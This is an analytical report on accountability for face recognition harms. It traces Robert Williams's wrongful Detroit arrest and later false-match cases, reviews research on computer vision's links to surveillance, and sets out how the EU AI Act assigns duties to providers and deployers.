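Donald Bussa, another Detroit detective, took over the case in May 2019. He put Williams's current licence photograph alongside pictures of five other men and tried to show them to the shop's staff. Shinola told him it did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and none of them viewed the photographs, including the salesperson who had spoken to the thief.

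Bussa asked Katherine Johnston, who worked for a firm that Shinola had hired to prevent theft, to identify the suspect. She had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same video as the police. Another detective told her that face recognition had already produced a match. While both detectives stood nearby, she compared the six photographs with a still from the video, which she had brought with her, and picked Williams.

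Johnston's choice was not independent evidence, because she had compared Williams's face with the same poor footage that the algorithm, Coulson and Coulson's colleague had used. If he happened to resemble the thief in that footage, all four comparisons could be wrong for the same reason.

This kind of line-up is weak evidence even with a real eyewitness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a suspect is guilty, and a witness would pick the real thief 60% of the time. If the police suspect an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a car parked nearby, a witness is no more likely to pick him than any of the other five men in the line-up, so the chance of picking him is at most one in six. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance that he is guilty rises from 10% to at least 29%.

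A face search, however, returns people who look like the thief. If a witness would pick an innocent lookalike half the time, the same choice raises the chance of guilt only from 10% to about 12%. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any line-up that starts from a face search. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such line-ups "rigged" and reports that one led to each wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit.

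### How the warning failed

A notice in bold capitals on Coulson's report described the result as "AN INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" and "NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO ARREST". Probable cause means the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest. The notice called for further investigation but did not specify what kind.

Bussa could therefore treat the line-up as the further investigation. He did not find out where Williams was at the time of the theft. Williams was on his way home from work outside Detroit. Bussa also thought the same thief had probably stolen from other shops, and the number plate police had from those thefts had no connection to Williams.

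Bussa left the warning out of his request for a warrant, where he wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit". He also omitted that the image was poor, that the match was to an expired licence, and that the witness had never seen the thief in person. He had no training as a detective. The supervisor who signed the request worked in timekeeping and had no experience of investigations. Bussa had gone to him because nobody in his own chain of command was in the office.

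The county prosecutor's office approved the request in August 2019, and a magistrate issued the warrant. Neither had received the video. Both relied on a detective's sworn account that left out the most important facts, so they bear much less blame than he does. But the request mentioned a video and a face search, and either could have asked to see the pictures.

That September, Detroit limited face recognition searches to investigations of violent crime and home invasion, and required two reviews of every lead. It did not reexamine earlier cases, so the warrant for Williams remained valid even though the new rules would have barred the search that led to it.

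During questioning, Williams held the shop's picture next to his face and asked the officers if they couldn't see that it showed someone else. They realised he was the wrong man but said they had no authority to release him, and he stayed in custody for about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

The notice clearly made the detective, Bussa, responsible for checking the lead. But everyone before him could treat his investigation as the safeguard, while he treated their result as evidence. Bussa's omissions were the worst fault, as those who would judge only the use of a technology say. But the state police could have reported that Williams was ninth on one list and missing from the other, which would have given Bussa a reason to doubt the lead and made it harder for him to call it a hit.

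Bussa had also pursued Michael Oliver after a face search and a line-up. Police arrested Oliver and held him for three days, in the same week that Bussa requested the warrant for Williams. Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, unlike those of the man in the video.

### The 2024 settlement

At a public meeting in July 2020, Detroit's chief lawyer said that the city would be "conceding liability" to Williams, and the police chief, James Craig, called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Detroit settled four years later, agreeing to pay Williams $300,000 (Gander Newsroom, 2024) and to change how its police use face recognition. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) contains the terms, which state that the agreement is not an admission of liability.

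- Police may not arrest anyone, or request a warrant, because of a face search alone or a face search plus a line-up. They need other reliable evidence.
- They need an independent reason to suspect someone before they hold a line-up. Only eyewitnesses may take part, the officer running it must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.
- The report on a lead must describe any flaws in the image. It must also give the date of the matching photograph and list any other photographs of that person in the database. Detectives must attach it to any request for a warrant.
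- The department must audit the arrests and warrants that followed a face search between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.
- It must train its officers, and for four years it may not weaken the new protections. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

The department also rewrote its notice, adding a warning that a result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database.

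These terms address most of what went wrong. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* predicted that they would "seriously mitigate the risk" of further false arrests, but there is little evidence yet on whether they have. The ACLU's page on the case announces the audit but gives no results, and the audit clause does not require the department to publish them.

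The record of the earlier rules is a reason for caution about the 2024 rules. In 2020 Craig said he was convinced that the September 2019 policy would have prevented Williams's arrest. That policy was in force in February 2023, when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The ACLU of Michigan (2023) described her case as the third known allegation of a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false match. The 2024 rules are stricter about line-ups, a problem the 2019 policy had not fixed.

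### Fargo, Florida, Reno and Kentucky

Detroit's settlement binds only Detroit. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she had never been to North Dakota. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to Fargo. She got out on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been more than 1,200 miles from the crime. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

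Lipps is suing Fargo and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck did not disclose that the search had used the photograph on the thief's fake identity card, not an image from the bank's cameras. If so, even a correct match would have shown only whose picture was on the card, not who had carried it into the bank. She also alleges that Fargo had no policy or training on face recognition. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo thought the result was not enough to support charges on its own. If that is right, officers could see the problem without new technology or laws.

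In Florida, Robert Dillon is suing the local police and also the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which oversees the face recognition system for the whole state. Police arrested him at home in 2024 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. His lawsuit alleges that the software had reported a "93% match" with poor surveillance images, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but it took him nearly a year to clear his record.

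The sheriff's office answered that its training makes clear that results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must find probable cause by other means. If an officer made an arrest because of a search alone, it said, liability "rests solely with any officer who did so". The Michigan notice divided duties in the same way. This describes the officer's duty fairly, but the office that runs a system can also decide who may use it and what officers see on the screen.

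In a lawsuit against the police in Reno, Nevada, the face recognition pipeline also includes a private company's cameras. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that the case raises questions about false matches and police reliance on private security systems. An officer who relies on such a system may be acting on a search that no police examiner has reviewed.

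The most important recent ruling came from a federal court in Kentucky on 6 November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio had been arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the town of Florence. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. That is the test for qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages.

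Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his finding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that no one would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Kilmer did anything wrong. He could still win or receive immunity later, and the ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. But unlike a notice on a report, it gives detectives a reason to fear paying damages if they rely on a match alone. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy that treated matches only as leads.

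### Who gets sued

Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective. Oliver also sued Bussa and the city, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Lipps, Dillon, Osorio and the plaintiff in Reno have sued police officers, police agencies or cities. DataWorks, Rank One and NEC were not defendants in Williams's case, and no ruling or settlement in these cases holds the maker of an algorithm liable for an arrest.

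Part of the reason is the law the plaintiffs use. Williams's main claims relied on a federal statute that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while exercising government power. A software company does not arrest anyone, and it can point out that a police officer made the decision. The statute is also hard to use against the state police, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1989, in a case against the same Michigan State Police, that a state is not a "person" whom people can sue under it.

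Under the settlement, the court could make Detroit change its line-ups, but DataWorks did not have to change its software, and the state police did not have to change their searches. Other police forces that sent blurry pictures to the state police would not have to follow Detroit's rules.

### The police case, and the missing numbers

Police have a serious argument for using face recognition. In many investigations, detectives have only a picture of the offender, and a search can give them somewhere to start. Craig roughly estimated that his force would misidentify people about 96% of the time if it used the technology by itself. But even if only one lead in 25 were right, it could be worth having in a murder investigation, provided detectives ruled out the other 24 people before arresting anyone.

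On this view, Williams's arrest was a failure of detective work, and banning the software would be like banning anonymous tips because some are false. But a detective has an obvious reason to doubt a stranger's tip, whereas a face search produces a person who looks like the suspect. A witness, a prosecutor and even the arresting officer can then compare the two pictures and feel they have confirmed the result themselves.

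CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026) reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is probably small compared with the number of searches, but no national total of searches exists. Such a total would also be a poor guide to the risk that someone the police arrest is the wrong person, because many searches produce no lead. A better measure would be the percentage of arrests made after a face search that were of the wrong person.

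The known cases are also probably an undercount. Lipps had bank records, and Osorio could show that he had not been at the bank. Someone who was home alone that day would find it harder to prove a mistake, and some defendants, like those in Washington County, might never learn about the search.

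## What the chains have in common, and how typical they are

In each of the seven chains, at least one party could have examined a harm but left it to somebody else. The table gives a clear example from each, with separate rows for the two withdrawn datasets.

| Chain | Who passed the question on | Reason | On whom they relied | Did that party do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET | The Army's researchers | The programme was for developing and testing algorithms | Trained police officers | Unknown, because nobody tested how officers chose from a list of faces |
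| Labeled Faces in the Wild | The dataset's creators | It was a test for research | Vendors and their customers | Several vendors advertised their scores instead |
| DukeMTMC | Duke's review board | It had approved a plan with limits on filming and access | The research team | No, the team filmed outdoors and put the videos on a public website |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Microsoft | The licence allowed only non-commercial research | People who downloaded the data | Often not: 18 of 21 code repositories with models trained on it allowed commercial use |
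| MegaFace to Clearview | The University of Washington | The photographs were public, and users agreed to terms | People who requested the data | Unknown for most of them |
| Ethnicity recognition | Wiley | The paper was about a technology, not its application | Dalian Minzu University, which had approved the study | Poorly: its consent form didn't say what the photographs were for |
| Rekognition | Amazon | It had advised police to use a 99% threshold | Police customers | Not in Washington County, which used no threshold |
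| The arrest of Robert Williams | Michigan State Police | The result was only a lead | A Detroit detective | No, he relied on a line-up based on the same video |

Nobody in the last column clearly did the work left to them, partly because chains in which someone did are less likely to come to light. If a detective drops a lead after finding an alibi, there is no arrest for a court to examine. The seven chains show how leaving someone else to deal with a harm can fail, but not how often it does.

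### The reasons they gave

Describing work as basic research doesn't identify who should consider its potential harm. Carlo Tomasi, who led the Duke project, said only that his group studied moving objects. FERET's researchers at least mentioned the police officer who would make the final decision.

Licence terms and the "only a lead" notice pass responsibility to whoever uses the data or the search result. Those who argue that their data was already public pass responsibility back to whoever made it public, as Stanford did with the cafe that had streamed the pictures and Clearview did with the people who had posted theirs. Ethics approval leaves responsibility with a committee that looks mainly at consent. Publishers still focused on consent when critics of the Uyghur research pressed them to do more. Springer Nature told Times Higher Education that it was asking editors to take extra care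 with papers where consent might not have been informed or freely given.

Michigan's notice was the best of these arrangements because it told a particular person that a match was not enough for an arrest. The notice failed partly because the report left out reasons to doubt the lead. A party that leaves a decision to someone else should also pass on what it knows.

The parties also differed in what they could have prevented. Amazon could have raised a default setting on its own, but the creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild could not stop a company from advertising its score on the benchmark. The harms differed in kind too. Nobody involved in the search for the watch thief wanted the wrong man in jail, but a company that sold Uyghur alerts was giving its customers what they had asked for, so more careful checking by the police would not have removed that harm.

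### Nineteen thousand papers and the patents that cite them

Face recognition is part of computer vision, the study of how computers interpret images. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), published in Nature in 2025, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined how often research in the whole field feeds into surveillance technology. They collected more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the field's main conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

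A team of six read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely, including the figures, and recorded the most specific kind of human data each one targeted.

| Data targeted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Spaces such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
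| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

In total, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), a press release in Japanese and English, gives the same figures for the published study.

The researchers searched the citing patents in the full collection by computer for words that suggested surveillance. Among papers from the 1990s that were cited in patents, 50% were cited in at least one patent with such a word. For the 2010s, the share was 79%, and the number of papers cited in such patents was more than five times as high.

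Most of that rise came from growth in patenting. The number of papers cited by at least one patent grew 3.5-fold, from 664 to 2,327, while the share of these papers linked to surveillance, initially 50%, grew by a factor of about 1.6.

The readers also noticed that authors often called people "objects". One patent referred to "objects such as people and vehicles". A paper on classifying objects did not mention people in its text, but tiny print in its first figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the classes. In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, said this wording makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

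There is also an innocent reason to say "objects", since the same program can often detect both chairs and pedestrians. But whatever the motive, a reviewer who reads that a system tracks objects has less reason to ask whether the people being tracked agreed to it.

### What the patent study can't show

The word search is the weakest part of the study. Its list contains "surveillance" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "office", "ad", "street" and "man". The researchers checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Ten patents are enough to catch a word that is usually misleading, but about a third of such checks would miss a word that is misleading in one patent out of ten.

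A paper counted if even one patent citing it contained a listed word, so papers cited by more patents were more likely to count. If 30% of patents contained a listed word for some incidental reason, a paper cited by five patents would have about an 83% chance of counting (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming the patents were independent. This makes the 79% hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't explain the rise since the 1990s, because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

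The definition of surveillance was also broad. It covered any gathering of data that can be connected to other people, so software that helps a car avoid pedestrians could count. Luca Soldaini, another of the researchers, defended this to 404 Media by saying that such cars film people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. The recordings are a real concern, but a reader who sees "surveillance patent" probably won't imagine software for avoiding pedestrians.

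A patent also doesn't show that a technology was deployed. A company can patent something it never builds, and can cite a paper as background without using its method. Kalluri and colleagues wrote that the uses they found were "fully anticipated by authors". This is fair for a paper that demonstrates its method on faces, but the word search covered only the patents, which other people may have written years later, so it cannot show what the upstream researchers had in mind.

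A narrower definition gives a very different number. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, used software to identify the tasks in about 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They counted six tasks as surveillance:

- face recognition
- person re-identification
- action recognition
- emotion recognition
- crowd counting
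- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

About 5.5% of the papers mentioned at least one of these tasks. In 2019, the share was 4% in the United States and the European Union and 6% in China. Papers on re-identification, the main use of the Duke footage, rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019.

The two results are compatible. Kalluri and colleagues counted only papers that a patent had cited, and included general methods that could be applied to people. Acharya and colleagues included papers that no patent had cited, but left out general methods such as removing noise from images. They acknowledged that this made their count conservative. Few vision papers, then, were specifically about watching people, but many more contributed methods that could help someone do it. These more general papers matter most for responsibility, because their authors could most plausibly say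 that how the methods were used was not their concern.

The chains also involved some of the field's central institutions. According to Trinity College Dublin, the institutions with the most papers linked to surveillance patents are Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Microsoft made MS-Celeb-1M, a Carnegie Mellon group released OpenFace, and eigenfaces came from MIT. Institutions that publish a lot will lead almost any such count, but the ranking is still evidence that the chains were not just the work of a few outsiders.

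### Interviews with 27 AI engineers

Patents do not show who a researcher expected to deal with the consequences. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who built AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The interviewees consistently acknowledged possible harms, but almost always thought dealing with them was someone else's job.

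Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that someone working on one part can ignore how the others work. Modularity saves effort and makes large programs possible, but it also encourages engineers to treat the people who will use their part, or be harmed by it, as outside the part and therefore outside their job.

The engineers' views depended partly on where they worked in the chain. An academic who had developed a general way to improve models couldn't think of any special concern about its use. Another engineer compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and whose customer uses one to make gun barrels. He didn't know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

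An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled a translation benchmark from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because others had built it and he thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. He expected the next engineer to know about bias.

The technical lead of a company that made virtual reality software for the defence industry worked close to the customer, but was glad that programme managers dealt with users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". His company chose its customers carefully, which people further upstream could not do. But he too saw some of the responsibility as someone else's, so passing it downstream did not guarantee that it would reach anyone who accepted it.

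Growth made this worse. One participant knew all of his project's current clients, but expected to lose track of what they did with the software if there were 10,000. Companies also gave little status to examining harm, for example by asking contractors to fill in the ethics forms. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, found the same attitude in 75 interviews. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out how to complete the paperwork for a release, and her colleagues left it to her from then on.

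Some of the 27 did act. One woman's team was asked to track garment workers' movements, and in the training videos she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Another team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn software that finds faces into software that identifies them. Anyone could still have trained such a system, but it would have taken more work.

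Widder and Nafus suggest several remedies. Companies could keep the modular approach but attach a document to each model, where every party adds what it knows about the model's flaws. They could strengthen the links between firms through contracts and through customers who ask harder questions. Or they could abandon modularity for some projects and build software slowly with the people it will affect. This last approach would reveal harms sooner, but it is hard to imagine using it for a general method that thousands of strangers download.

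The interviews fit the face recognition chains well, though few of them were about face recognition. They can't show that the number of parties caused the engineers' attitude, because there was no comparison group of engineers who built and ran a whole system themselves. People are also poor judges of how the presence of others affects them, as the students in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment showed.

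### What face recognition researchers told Nature

In 2020 Nature surveyed 480 researchers who worked on face recognition, computer vision and AI, two-thirds of them in Europe and North America. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports the results.

Of the 480, 193 (40%) said researchers should get informed consent from the people in a dataset's pictures, while others thought it was enough to follow the terms of a photograph's licence. Most (71%) said that biometric research on vulnerable groups was or might be unethical even with consent. Just under half thought that face recognition research should require approval from an ethics board, but far fewer were confident that the boards could do the job.

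More than 40% of respondents wanted to ban real-time mass surveillance with face recognition. But respondents were relatively comfortable with police using the technology in forensic work, the kind of use that led to Williams's arrest. More than half wanted more training in the ethics of the subject, and only about a quarter of that group had received any.

The survey suggests that researchers were not generally indifferent. It also shows how little they agreed, so the field was unlikely to police itself. Respondents may have been more interested in ethics than their colleagues, and an opinion about consent doesn't show what someone does when a deadline is near and a free dataset is available.

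More recent evidence suggests that researchers who raise concerns can be discouraged. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), junior AI researchers describe raising the Nature patent study and the uses of their field with more established colleagues, who encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology. Some colleagues also warned them against becoming known merely as "the ethics person". The junior researchers thought this advice reflected a belief that the technology was inevitable.

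### Was responsibility diffused?

If diffusion of responsibility explains the chains, we would expect the parties to have recognised a possible harm and assumed that somebody else would handle it. The engineers in the interviews did this, and the Stanford cafe footage, Rekognition in Washington County and the Williams arrest also fit the pattern.

It is a poor explanation of FERET, where a single programme controlled all the contracts. It also doesn't explain why Google withheld its face search tool or why Joseph Redmon gave up vision research, even though others could continue the work without them.

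Some organisations may also prefer to leave responsibility unclear. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research arguing that organisations can treat the absence of accountability as a resource. Amazon had an incentive to let its customers choose the threshold, because a strict setting would have hidden some correct matches and might have made the product less attractive to detectives. Responsibility can also diffuse for psychological reasons, without any such motive, so companies can end up with the same arrangement for innocent or self-interested reasons.

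### Was surveillance the purpose?

The alternative is that little was overlooked, because the people who paid for the technology wanted surveillance. FERET's sponsors said so openly, as did the organisers of the later Colorado competition. Clearview and the companies that tested Uyghur alerts fit this explanation even better. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) trace military and surveillance ties through the sponsors of vision conferences, and argue that the field presents itself as neutral despite its roots in military funding. Some current research states its purpose in its title. *VESSI* (2026), short for "VLM-Enhanced Support for Surveillance and Investigations", uses models that interpret both images and text.

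But a researcher may not share the funder's purpose. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) is a critical study of military funding for AI research, and in its acknowledgements one of its authors thanks military funders for partly supporting his other work. The explanation also doesn't fit Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose creators were trying to give researchers a more realistic test.

A surveillance purpose also does not explain the most important gap, which is that FERET never tested whether the software would lead officers to the wrong people. An agency that wants to find criminals has good reason to care about this. Even when a party has set the purpose of a technology, it is possible that no one takes responsibility for the harm it does.

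### Were researchers right to leave it to law?

Some people think the researchers did nothing wrong by leaving these questions alone. A computer scientist has no mandate to decide which tools the police may have, and voters can't remove a professor or Google's chairman as they can a legislator. Researchers also disagree with one another, as the Nature survey showed, so if they made the decision, it would depend on who happened to have the idea. Anil Jain, a prominent biometrics researcher, warned in Nature's article against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange".

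This is a good argument about who should decide on use. It is less convincing as a reason not to examine harm, because lawmakers need information that researchers are often the first to have. For years, Labeled Faces in the Wild explained the limits of its scores mainly to specialists. Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, published results that a senator could use, while leaving the decision to others.

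Deference is also reasonable only if there is someone to defer to. Detroit, for example, had no policy on face recognition when its police requested the search that led to Williams. In 2014, most of the laws that a researcher might have left such questions to did not exist.

Examining misuse in advance need not take much effort. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) introduces a benchmark for finding a particular object in a large collection of pictures, and notes that the same ability could help someone carry out surveillance by tracing a building or a vehicle. The researchers built the dataset from things such as landmarks and products, and released it only for testing. These steps were easier for them than they would be for anyone who studies faces, but the example shows that a dataset's creators can consider surveillance before they release it.

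Purpose best explains why some of these systems exist, while diffusion of responsibility best explains why the safeguards around Rekognition and the Michigan search failed. Deference to law justifies leaving decisions about use to others, but not keeping quiet about known limits.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An experiment could test for diffusion of responsibility. Researchers would all assess the same project for possible misuse, but half would first hear that an ethics board would review it. If that half raised fewer concerns, the presence of another safeguard would be part of the cause. Nobody appears to have run this test on face recognition researchers.

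*REFLECTing SPERET* (Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues, 2025) presents questionnaires that could help, although they were developed for a neighbouring field, eye tracking. The questions cover whether a project's results could serve an unintended use and who is responsible for correcting mistakes. The 20 researchers whose written answers the paper analyses mentioned privacy more than any other concern, and their sense of responsibility changed as projects matured. But they filled in the questionnaire at workshops on privacy and ethics, so they were already thinking about the subject.

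To test the claim about purpose, historians would need grant proposals, minutes and emails. If FERET's sponsors discussed wrongful suspicion and accepted the risk, somebody did take responsibility for the question, and diffusion of responsibility is the wrong explanation for that programme. Comparing projects with and without police or military backing would also help. If surveillance goals were the main reason harm went unexamined, projects without such goals should have examined it more often. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a counterexample, since its 2007 report did not discuss misuse either, but a proper test would need many more projects.

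Deference to law is the easiest explanation to check, because much of the evidence is public. People who sincerely leave a question to lawmakers should be willing to tell them what they know, and should not oppose a law because it would restrict their own work. Microsoft's record is mixed. It asked for regulation, but its researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M after the company withdrew it.

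## How law divides duties between developers, suppliers and users

Researchers who leave the question of harm to lawmakers are relying on the law to make someone responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, does this for much of the pipeline. It bans a few uses of AI, classes others as high-risk, and places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a police force.

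Systems that identify people at a distance are high-risk, but most rules for them do not apply yet. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including those on scraping faces and on most live identification by police |
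| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as face search (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

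Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

Many police forces will have even longer. The high-risk rules exempt a system that is already on the market when the rules take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling copies of the old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force could therefore buy a face search product in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the rules covered it.

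### Research, scraping and live cameras

The Act does not apply to AI systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). FERET's laboratory tests would have been exempt, but the trial at the Tampa Super Bowl probably would not have been.

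The Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, gives freedom of science as a reason for the exemption. It also says that researchers should follow recognised ethical standards, but the ethics boards at Duke and Colorado applied such standards mainly to the people in the pictures. The exemption is reasonable for a student whose method may never become a product, but it also means that the Act affects researchers' choices of training data and benchmarks only later, through whoever sells a product.

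Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or of security camera footage. Clearview's system closely fits this description. But the ban applies to the scraping tool and does not expressly cover a company that trains a model on faces someone else has already scraped. Microsoft could also have argued that MS-Celeb-1M was targeted, because the company searched for particular names.

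Another ban covers systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, religion or political opinions, among other things. It seems to outlaw a European version of the Uyghur alert, but it makes an exception for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Police could try to rely on that exception, though they would still have to obey laws against discrimination.

The Act is much stricter about live identification. Police may use it in public places only for one of three purposes:

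- to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find someone suspected of a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The country must first pass a law that allows such use. The police must then assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must delete everything if approval is refused. A scan of a whole stadium that picked out petty criminals would almost certainly be illegal.

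### Who counts as the provider

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the data, document how the system works, explain its limits to users and have it assessed before sale. For remote identification, Article 14 also requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though a country can exempt its police if its law treats this requirement as disproportionate. In the Michigan search for the watch thief, the second reviewer saw only the first examiner's finished report, which would probably not count as a separate check.

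A deployer must follow the system's instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page on the European Commission's help site. Police who search recorded images for a particular suspect need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. But Article 26 exempts an initial search that uses facts linked to the crime to identify a possible suspect. The Michigan search was of this kind, so Article 26 would not have required a judge to approve it.

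Police also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on such a search alone. The Detroit detective could have argued that he met this requirement because he also had a line-up.

Other companies can take over the provider's duties. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a business or public body becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
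- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The Washington County sheriff's office built its own face search tool on Amazon's general service, so the EU rules would probably have made the office the tool's provider, with all the duties of a company that sells such a tool.

The original provider then loses its duties for the changed system but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes documentation, access for testing, and information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. Such information could have helped Michigan's examiners. But the original provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that truly does not want such customers, but it also means that one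 sentence in the terms of use can end the duty to share what the company knows. A customer who ignores that sentence will know less about the system's failures.

Companies that supply a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and access they will give. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to punish breaches. The final amendment made breaches punishable. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% for banned practices.

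### Makers of general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do many tasks and become part of many products. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model's maker must document it and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents.

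Makers of less capable general-purpose models have no comparable duties once a model is on the market. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, points out that these makers and the companies using their models don't have to tell each other about serious incidents. If a flaw in one such model harmed people through ten products, each company might treat its case as isolated.

The Act does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test under which a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁴ operations. According to CMS, the new provider's duties cover only its modification.

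This test is easy to apply, and it means a small firm does not have to document a model it did not train. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger, because a little further training can change what a model will help people do.

### One face dataset, four parties

Suppose in 2028 a European university releases a million photographs of faces. A company trains a face recognition model on them, an integrator adapts the model and sells it as a search product, and a police force in the EU buys it.

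The university has no duties under the AI Act for releasing the photographs, because a dataset is neither an AI system nor a model. The Act does not require it to record who downloads the photographs, or to warn those users if it withdraws the dataset. Data protection law still applies, so the university needs a legal basis for using people's pictures. But neither law requires it to study what a better face search would mean for the people police look for.

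The company's model turns faces into templates and does little else, so it isn't a general-purpose model. As a supplier, the company must agree in writing with the integrator on information and technical access. If it gave the model away under an open-source licence, as Carnegie Mellon did with OpenFace, it would not have this duty, and the integrator would have to discover the model's weaknesses by itself.

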